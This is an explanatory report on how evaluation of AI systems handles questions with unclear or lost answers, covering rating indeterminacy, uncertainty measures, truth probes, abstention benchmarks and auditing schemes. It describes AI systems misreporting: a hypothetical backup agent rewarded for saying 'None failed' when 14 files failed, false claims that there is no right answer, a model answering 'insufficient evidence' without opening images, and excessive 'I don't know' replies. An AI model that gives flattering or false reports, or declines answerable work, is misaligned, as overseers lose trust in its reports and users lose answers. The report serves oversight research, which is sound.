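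Predicting how raters will judge a text is fine if that is what the user wants. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes its scores for comments as based on the "perceived impact" that a text may have in a conversation. The question of how a given group of readers would perceive a comment has an answer, and a survey can find it. The mistake is to later present the same score as a measure of the comment itself, without mentioning the readers.

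### Letting raters mark every reasonable label

Forced choice also hides what the raters thought. One rater may be sure a reply is toxic, while another thinks either label would be reasonable and picks "toxic" because she has to pick something. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the second rater's situation *rating indeterminacy*. They propose asking each rater to mark every label that could reasonably apply. The labels she marks are her *response set*.

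Here are four groups of 100 raters who would all produce the same 70 votes for "toxic" under forced choice:

| Would mark only "toxic" | Would mark only "not toxic" | Would mark both | Of those, how many pick "toxic" if forced | Response sets with "toxic" | Response sets with "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | – | 70 | 30 |
| 55 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 85 | 45 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
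| 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

The raters in the top row disagree, while those in the bottom row all agree that both labels are reasonable. Nobody who sees only the 70 votes can tell these groups apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover response sets from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that its instructions cover what raters should do when several labels seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option achieves this if raters are instructed to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

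The most interesting result of Alxatib and Pelletier's line-up experiment depended on the students judging "he is tall" and "he is not tall" separately instead of choosing between them.

The same problem affects the choice of an AI judge. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade the outputs of another because human raters are slow and expensive. To pick a judge, they usually collect forced choices from people and from several candidate models, then choose the model that agrees with the people most often.

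This can go wrong even if the human raters are careful. Suppose they find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a reply, and choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge A also finds both labels reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B finds only "not toxic" reasonable. By the usual method, B agrees with the raters and A doesn't. But if a website wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, A will remove this reply, as the raters' response sets imply it should, and B will leave it up.

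The response-set method compares the judges in a different way:

1. Ask people, and each candidate judge, to mark every reasonable label for each item. Run the judge several times per item, since its answers vary.
2. For each item and label, work out what share of the response sets contain that label. The second row of the table gives 0.85 for "toxic" and 0.45 for "not toxic".
3. Take the squared differences between the judge's shares and the people's, and average them over all the items. The best judge has the lowest average.
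4. Let whoever uses the judge decide what to do about divided cases. A cautious site might remove a reply if half the response sets contain "toxic". A site that removed replies only at 80 per cent would leave up the reply in the top row and remove the other three.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small's decisions on the toxicity task were the most consistent with people's response sets, but it ranked second from bottom under forced choice.

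The 31 per cent depends on an assumption, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative label would have marked the positive one as well. They tried a range of rates based on the models, which they could ask both ways. On a task about how fluent summaries are, the estimated rate ran from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another. The study therefore shows how badly the usual method could do if people resemble the models in this respect, which still has to be checked. Checking may not take much data, since 100 items rated both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit in simulations.

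Even real response sets would not show which raters had met a question with no answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. A rater might mark both "threat" and "not a threat" for "I'll get you for this" because she can't tell whether the writer was joking. The writer presumably knows, so the answer may be a hidden fact. She might also mark both labels for "That was a stupid thing to say" although she understands the remark perfectly. The developer could ask her what further information would help her choose. If she can name some, the developer should try to supply it before concluding that there is no answer.

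### One uncertainty score for different problems

Developers also measure a model's uncertainty so they can withhold its least reliable answers. Most measures give a single number. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) tested whether such a number still works when uncertainty also comes from sources other than the model's ignorance.

They built 539 matched sets of three questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another accepts any one of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is ambiguous because GPT-5 and human editors removed a detail needed to answer it. It might ask which faction "he" led in that war, without saying who he was. People checked every question, and the three versions are close in subject and form, so differences in subject matter should not explain the results.

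The team applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models. Some measures use the probability that the model gives to its own words. Some compare several answers to the same question, on the theory that a model which knows the answer will keep repeating it. Others combine these signals, and one simply asks the model how confident it is. The score below says how well a measure ranks bad answers as more uncertain than good ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The figures are averages over the five models, for four of the measures:

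| Measure | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic density (a combined measure) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures did worse on average when either complication appeared, with exceptions for particular models. With Qwen-2.5-14b, for example, seven measures scored slightly higher on questions with several valid answers.

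The two complications distort the measures in opposite directions. If a model knows *N* equally good answers and divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/*N*, and the usual measure of uncertainty for any one of them is ln *N*, so the model looks more ignorant the more correct answers it knows. With two factions to choose from, the score is about 0.69, the same as for a model that knows only that the answer is one of two names, one right and one wrong.

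On ambiguous questions the models almost never asked what the question meant. They settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so they looked confident. (Goloburda and colleagues counted any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, which seems fair for questions that people had checked were impossible to answer as written.)

Questions with several correct answers and ambiguous questions both differ from questions with no fact of the matter. "Name one of the two factions" has two correct answers, and an ambiguous question usually has one once the asker clarifies it. The study did not include borderline cases, so it does not show how the measures would treat them. They might mislead in either of two ways: a model that says "tall" half the time about a man of 1.8 metres will look ignorant of his height, and one that always says "tall" will look as though it has found the boundary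 between tall and not tall.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes looking for ambiguity before the model answers. Given "Who won the championship in 2024?", its method identifies which championships the question might mean and estimates the uncertainty from those interpretations. This takes less computation than generating answers to each, and it prevents gaps in the model's knowledge of sport from affecting the estimate. For vague words, though, we can't leave out the answers, because having many reasonable sharpenings matters only when the answer changes between them.

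### A truth probe with no place for "neither"

If overseers' labels are unreliable, one might try to bypass them and read the truth from inside the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an influential way of doing this. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, without telling it any correct answers:

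1. Write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and record its internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for "No". This makes it harder for the probe to succeed by noticing which word came last.
4. Train the probe to turn the activity into two numbers between 0 and 1: *p*⁺, the probability that "Yes" is right, and *p*⁻, the probability that "No" is right.

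With no answers to learn from, the probe needs some other target. Burns and colleagues used the logical relation between a statement and its negation, and trained the probe to minimise

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the *consistency* term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The other part is the *confidence* term. Without it the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. Three pairs of outputs show what the formula rewards:

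| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss | What the pair could express |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the answer is yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes and no are equally likely |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | neither answer is correct |

So the loss is small when the probe's two numbers represent ignorance, and four times as large when they represent rejecting both answers, as Field would in a borderline case. It is zero only if one number is 1 and the other is 0.

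Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as a version of excluded middle, on which "every statement must be either true or false". This report calls that principle bivalence. But the confidence term alone does not require bivalence, because it does not penalize (0, 0), or "neither". Only the consistency term rules that answer out.

Even a probe that learned to output (0, 0) would not help its user, because Burns and colleagues get the final answer by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives 0.5 for both (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). PhilPapers' survey scores merged the two attitudes in the same way.

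Burns and colleagues meant the probe for questions with a well-defined answer, such as whether cats are mammals, and none of this was a mistake on those questions. Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly. When misleading examples in the prompt cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the probe's accuracy did not fall.

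It was less clear that the probe had found the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. If the probe outputs (1, 0) for questions that have the feature and (0, 1) for the rest, every pair has zero loss. The feature could be "the answer is yes" or, equally, "most raters would say yes".

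The experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews and added to each a statement, chosen at random, that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied. Probes trained on the model's activations accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. When the prompts instead ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, many of the probes learned to tell those two words apart.

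*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the standard terms for this danger. A "direct translator" reports what a model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. For the two abusive accounts, login records could reveal the difference by contradicting the judge. For the borderline reply, a direct translator could report what the words mean, how people would react and that people disagree about the label, but it would have no verdict to report. A human simulator would give a verdict anyway, and no later discovery could show that it was wrong.

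More recent tests include questions that may have no answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what people ought to do. They wanted extreme scores for the solutions, which were right or wrong, and middling scores for the political claims. They measured what share of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50 per cent would mean a method was no more confident about mathematics than about politics. The share was below 60 per cent for every method that worked without correct answers to the target questions, including the truth probe, although some of these methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

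This is good evidence of overconfidence but weaker evidence about indeterminacy. Some philosophers think political claims of this kind are true or false. Even if the methods had produced a middling score, it would not have shown whether the model lacked an answer or the question had none. Canavan and colleagues also note that mixing such different material is unrealistic.

The obvious fix seems to be adding a third category. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither, and tested it on 16 models. It did much better than two-way probes, which often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the internal directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, which casts some doubt on methods that assume they are.

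But their "neither" statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which stand for whatever a model could not have learned. The paper counts a statement as "neither" if the model's knowledge does not sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. An obscure fact about a real village would qualify, and a borderline case of "tall" might too, so the third category still combines the two kinds of question. To separate them, a test would need at least two sets of statements, one about real but obscure facts and one about borderline cases whose details the model knows well.

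### When a decision needs a line

The best defence of forced labels is that the website must either remove the reply or leave it up, and a "maybe" only passes that decision to someone else. People who post the same sentence can also reasonably expect the same treatment. A developer may therefore say that she used the raters' majority vote to decide what to remove, not to discover whether the reply is toxic.

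This is a good reason to have a line, but not to draw it this way. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes for labels. In *descriptive* labelling, raters give their own views, so the data work like a survey. In *prescriptive* labelling, raters apply one view, written down in guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues advise developers to choose one and to say which. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) adds that someone building a content moderation system would choose the prescriptive kind. Asking 100 people whether a reply is "toxic" and treating the majority view as correct mixes the two, because it collects people's opinions and then treats them as applications of a rule that nobody wrote.

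Suppose the website does write a rule: "Remove any reply that insults another participant. Criticising what someone said does not count." The reply "That was a stupid thing to say" now clearly stays up. If a few raters still mark it for removal, they have misread the rule, and the developer can correct them instead of averaging in their answers. A score of 0.7 can also express uncertainty about a fact again. For example, if another reply calls "Badger" an idiot, the model might be 70 per cent confident that Badger is the nickname of someone in the conversation, a hidden fact that the site can look up.

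The rule works here because it gives the site the ruling it needed on what to remove. It would not help a researcher who wants to know how many readers the reply would drive away. She should keep the survey, report the 70 per cent as a result about a named group, and let respondents mark both labels.

A rule also has borderline cases. "Some people never learn" may be a borderline insult to another participant even if everyone knows whom the writer meant. If only a few such replies turn up each week, a "maybe" label that sends them to a moderator is probably enough, but if there are thousands, the rule needs another clause. If raters trying to follow the rule still split 70 to 30 on a large share of replies, the site has replaced one vague word with another.

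*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually record a label without the guideline they relied on, so nobody can later tell which guideline produced which label. It proposes storing both. The entry for our reply would then be "stays up, under the clause about criticism" instead of "not toxic". If the site changed that clause next year, it could find the affected replies and label them again. A developer who used the data to train a chatbot could teach it to say that a reply breaks the site's rule against insults, a claim that is true or false, without teaching it that every reply is in fact either toxic or not.

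## Overseeing AI as if an unknown answer did not exist

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and treat a hidden fact as a matter of opinion. This is tempting when she can't check an answer, because she can still judge how it reads.

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's backups. One night the backup program records in its log that 14 files failed to copy. The agent reads the log, and then a routine clean-up deletes it. In the morning the manager asks how many files failed. The rater who grades the agent's reply for training never saw the log, so she scores the reply on its tone and on how well it fits what she expected. Her scores might be:

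| The agent's reply | Score if the log said 14 | Score if the log said 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "None failed. Everything is in order." | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Fourteen failed." | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know." | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two columns are identical because the score doesn't depend on what the log recorded. Training on such scores pushes the agent to report what the raters expect, in this case that none failed, whatever happened overnight.

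Any mark the rater gave for accuracy would have been a guess, but she didn't have to give one. She could have left the reply unscored, as Metaculus does with a question when the source of the answer has disappeared. An unscored reply gives the agent no reason to be accurate, but it doesn't reward a comforting falsehood either.

### Why "there is no right answer" is a false report

Suppose the agent replies, "The log is gone, so there's no right answer about how many files failed." The log recorded 14 failures, so 14 is the right answer. The reply sounds more modest than giving a number, but it is as false as "None failed".

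An agent that says "I don't know" is describing its own knowledge, and the statement would be true if it had never opened the log. "There is no right answer" is a claim about the backup. If that claim were true, a colleague who remembered seeing 14 would not be right, an agent that had reported 0 would not be wrong, and a technician who offered to recover the log from the disk would be wasting her time.

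The log has left effects, since fourteen files are missing from the backup and the agent's own record of the night may still contain the text it read. The agent therefore can't defend itself with Łukasiewicz's view that a past event stops being a fact once its last effects have gone. Denying that a question has an answer also requires a reason, such as a vague word or a false assumption, and "How many files failed?" contains neither.

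The manager may also supply a false answer himself, for example by writing, "Since nothing failed last night, please reassure the clients." *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems with an unsupported claim attached. Models could point out that a fact was missing when asked for it, but they tended to use the same fact without objecting when the question asserted it. Accepting what the other person takes for granted is normal cooperation in conversation, as the paper notes, but it is a bad habit in an agent that is the only one to have seen what a log contained.

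### What tests count as a correct abstention

Researchers test whether models *abstain*, or decline to give a definite answer, when a question can't be answered as it stands. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on the 20 datasets that make up *AbstentionBench*. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite final answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this comes from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, because models learn nothing from such rewards about questions that have no checkable answer.

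Those models are now old, but a recent one did badly on the part of a medical test where it should have declined to answer. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, in *Jev in Medicine*, gave GPT-6 Sol 1,373 multiple-choice questions, each with "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" among the options. It got 94.6 per cent of the ordinary questions right, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 14 of the 162 questions (8.6 per cent) where that was the correct choice.

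The low figure doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol can't abstain. Its prompt didn't include a warning that some questions were unanswerable, and with such a warning an older model, GPT-4o, went from 3.7 per cent to between 44 and 52 per cent. The questions are also odd. A hundred of the 162 are about an organ that doesn't exist, and others are malformed or refer to missing images. If a question asks what an imaginary organ does, "None of the above" is arguably a good answer too.

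The mixture matters more for our purposes than the score. Tests of abstention contain questions that call for quite different replies:

| Question | Is there an answer? | A helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a drug should my dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | yes, but it depends on a weight the model hasn't been given | "How much does she weigh?" |
| What did the deleted log say? | yes, but it may be lost | "I don't know." |
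| In what year did Caesar become emperor? | no, because he never did | "He was never emperor." |
| What is 1 divided by 0? | no, by the rules of arithmetic | "It's undefined." |
| Is chocolate ice cream better than coffee? | perhaps none that binds everyone | "That depends on your taste." |

AbstentionBench separates several of these kinds in its results, but the language model that judges the replies records only whether the tested model abstained. All five replies in the table would count as abstentions. "There's no right answer" would presumably count too as a reply to the question about the dog, though a vet who said that would be wrong. A model can therefore get full marks without being able to tell a lost fact from a question that has no answer.

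Some tests create the need to abstain by changing the answer options. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions based on scientific papers and replaces the correct option with a wrong one. The model is then supposed to abstain, although the answer is still in the paper. It would be correct to say that none of the options is right, but not that the question has no right answer.

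Newer models sometimes abstain often. In *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge with four options per question, GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" 96.4 per cent of the time on questions about January to September 2026. When it did choose an option, it was right 98.4 per cent of the time. But when it was not allowed to abstain, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. So it answered "I don't know" to many questions about which it had some useful information.

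Abstaining can also hide a failure to look. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents use satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed, and may reply "insufficient evidence". Most of the models tested gave that reply in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. But GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 38.8 per cent of runs on questions about recognising things in the images, where the evidence was sufficient. Most of the time it did so without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. In those cases "insufficient evidence" was a false statement about the images, but an overseer who treats every abstention as honest caution would reward it.

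### When "not in my sources" becomes "does not exist"

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured something close to the mistake about the log. They gave models access to pages from a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, and asked 300 questions about things described only in later pages. One question was how many points of protection copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki didn't document this armour until July 2025.

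Gemma 4 31B replied that its sources listed only other kinds of horse armour and didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a *premise denial* and score it separately from admitting ignorance. They count it as a mistake even if the item really doesn't exist, because the model's sources gave it no grounds for saying so.

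Without access to the wiki, switching on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit ignorance, and made none more likely to. In most cases where a model stopped admitting ignorance, it denied the question's premise instead. This finding changed when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions, as a more lenient judge might. So a test that treats "I don't know" and "there is no such thing" as equivalent can miss a shift from one to the other.

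In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models either answer a question or classify why they couldn't. The two possible reasons were that the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and that the question was fine but beyond the model's abilities. The models were fairly good at identifying faulty questions and much less reliable at identifying questions beyond their abilities. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 for the first and 29 for the second.

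Extended reasoning again made some models worse at recognising their own limits. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 on this measure without extended reasoning and 0 with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that training a model to solve problems leads it to treat problems as solvable and to attribute its failures to the question. An overseer who accepts "the question is unclear" without checking would encourage this.

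Even this test doesn't separate lost facts from questions with no fact of the matter. Its unanswerable questions include the SelfAware set, which *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes. Three annotators agreed that all 1,032 questions in the set were unanswerable, but for some the reason is a lack of scientific consensus, while others are about the future, completely subjective or philosophical. A scientific dispute may well have an answer that someone will find, while a question of taste may have none. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware out of AbstentionBench because nobody had labelled its questions by type.

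### Signals of unanswerability inside a model

A model's internal activity might show why it abstains when its replies don't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal activity of reasoning models indicates whether a mathematics problem can be solved, but their replies often omit this. There may be one internal signal for "this can't be answered" or several.

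Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, investigated this with six language models. They trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one dataset and then tried them on another. A score of 1 in this table means that the probe ranked every unanswerable question above every answerable one, and 0.5 is what chance would give:

| The probe learned from | Kamiński and colleagues tried it on | Scores across the six models |
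|---|---|---|
| mathematics problems with missing information | a second set of such problems | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| passages that don't contain the answer | a second set of such passages | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| SelfAware, which asks things nobody is supposed to know | mathematics problems with missing information | 0.46 to 0.57 |

So a signal carries over well between datasets whose questions lack answers for the same reason. Transfer between mathematics and passages depended heavily on the model and the layer probed.

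Kamiński and colleagues concluded that it is unresolved whether models represent "nobody knows" separately from "you haven't told me enough". The last row seems to show that they do, but the wording of the SelfAware questions can reveal which ones are unanswerable. The unanswerable questions, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", come from a different source than the answerable ones, and a simple classifier that sees only the words used can score 0.94. When the researchers removed the part of the internal activity that the wording could predict, the scores in the last row rose to between 0.53 and 0.80.

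Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found more overlap in an earlier study, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They looked for a single direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes passages with an answer from passages without one. After they adjusted the cut-off for each new dataset, this direction worked fairly well on SelfAware (71 to 79 out of 100) and less well on questions with false assumptions (59 to 62).

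But the direction may be as closely related to declining to answer as to a question being unanswerable. When Lavi and colleagues artificially strengthened it, their two models declined 97 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 95 per cent of the answerable ones. Such a signal might help an overseer predict whether a model will decline, without showing whether the model has good reason to.

It is also not clear that a probe is the best way to get a model to abstain. Kamiński and colleagues used their probes to decide when a model should decline to answer, which worked better than no intervention but not as well as a one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate. The probes also worked poorly in conversations, where they usually classified the user's information as sufficient one or two turns too early. And since the SelfAware questions mix unsolved problems with matters of taste, an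 overseer couldn't use a probe trained on them to distinguish the two.

### Grading answers that are hard to check

The company with the backups could copy some of its logs before deleting them, without the agent or the rater knowing which ones. Where a copy exists, an auditor would compare it with the agent's report and, if the report is false, replace the rater's score with a penalty.

Let *c* be the share of logs with a copy and *F* the size of the penalty. In the example above, a false "None failed" normally scores 0.8 and a true "Fourteen failed" scores 0.5. Honesty pays on average if

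$$0.8\,(1-c)-cF<0.5$$

If the company copies one log in twenty, the penalty has to be greater than 5.2. If the penalty is only 1, the company has to copy more than one log in six. If it copies none, no penalty is large enough.

The auditor should also penalise "There's no right answer", because the copy shows that there was one. "I don't know" is harder to judge, because it is honest if the agent never read the log and false if it did. The copy doesn't show whether the agent read the log, so the auditor also needs a record of the files the agent opened. The agent must also be unable to tell which logs have copies, or it could learn to be accurate about only those.

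A penalty for errors shouldn't force a model to choose between guessing and saying nothing. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) scores an answer about a date at −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the model declines. A correct answer scores 1 for the exact day, but only about 0.54 for the year. Suppose a model is 30 per cent sure of the day on which someone was born and 90 per cent sure of the year. On average, it would score −0.4 by naming the day and about 0.39 by naming the year. Similarly, an agent that remembers only that the number of failed files had two digits can say so, which is true and more useful than "I don't know".

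Researchers can test a grader by hiding a known answer from it, rather than from the model. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this by asking language models to judge proposed answers to 500 very hard questions with known answers. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved 91 per cent of the right answers, but only 13 per cent of the answers it approved were right. The most selective method required two models to approve an answer after repeated checks of its facts, logic and relevance. Of the answers this method approved, 40 per cent were right, but it rejected three quarters of all the right answers. Simple graders also tended to overrate answers from their own company's models.

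Nie and colleagues wanted such graders for questions that nobody had answered yet. They collected 500 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had several models attempt them. A somewhat simpler version of the grading method approved at least one answer to 144 of the questions. By 22 September 2025, people had checked the approved answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for 10. The true rate may be higher, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A common fault was citing works that don't exist, which the grader couldn't detect because it had no way to look them up.

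Those were the models of 2025, and AI systems have since helped solve much harder problems. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release, because Lean checks every step. No such program can check an answer about history or a half-remembered novel, so a person or another model must still check the sources, even when a better model gives the answer.

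An overseer can also wait, storing an answer and scoring it when evidence turns up. Forecasts are scored this way after an event, and guesses about an unread scroll could be scored if researchers later manage to read it. DeclineCraft is similar because its correct answers come from wiki pages written after the ones the models could use. But evidence doesn't turn up at random. Someone will probably notice if 14 important files are missing, but may never notice if the files were dull. If the company scores only the reports it can later check, the agent may learn to be accurate only about failures that people are likely to discover.

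All these methods compare a reply with something that was already true, so they work only for questions that have an answer. Nie and colleagues tried to ensure this by keeping a question only if a language model classified it, three times out of three, as well defined, solvable in principle and objective.

An auditor has to take the same care. Suppose the manager had asked whether anything serious went wrong in the night, and that 14 failures is a borderline case of "serious". A hidden copy of the log would show which 14 files failed. If the auditor writes "yes, serious" on the answer sheet, she is making a ruling. An agent that reports the 14 failures and calls them minor has disagreed with her ruling, but it has reported the contents of the log accurately.
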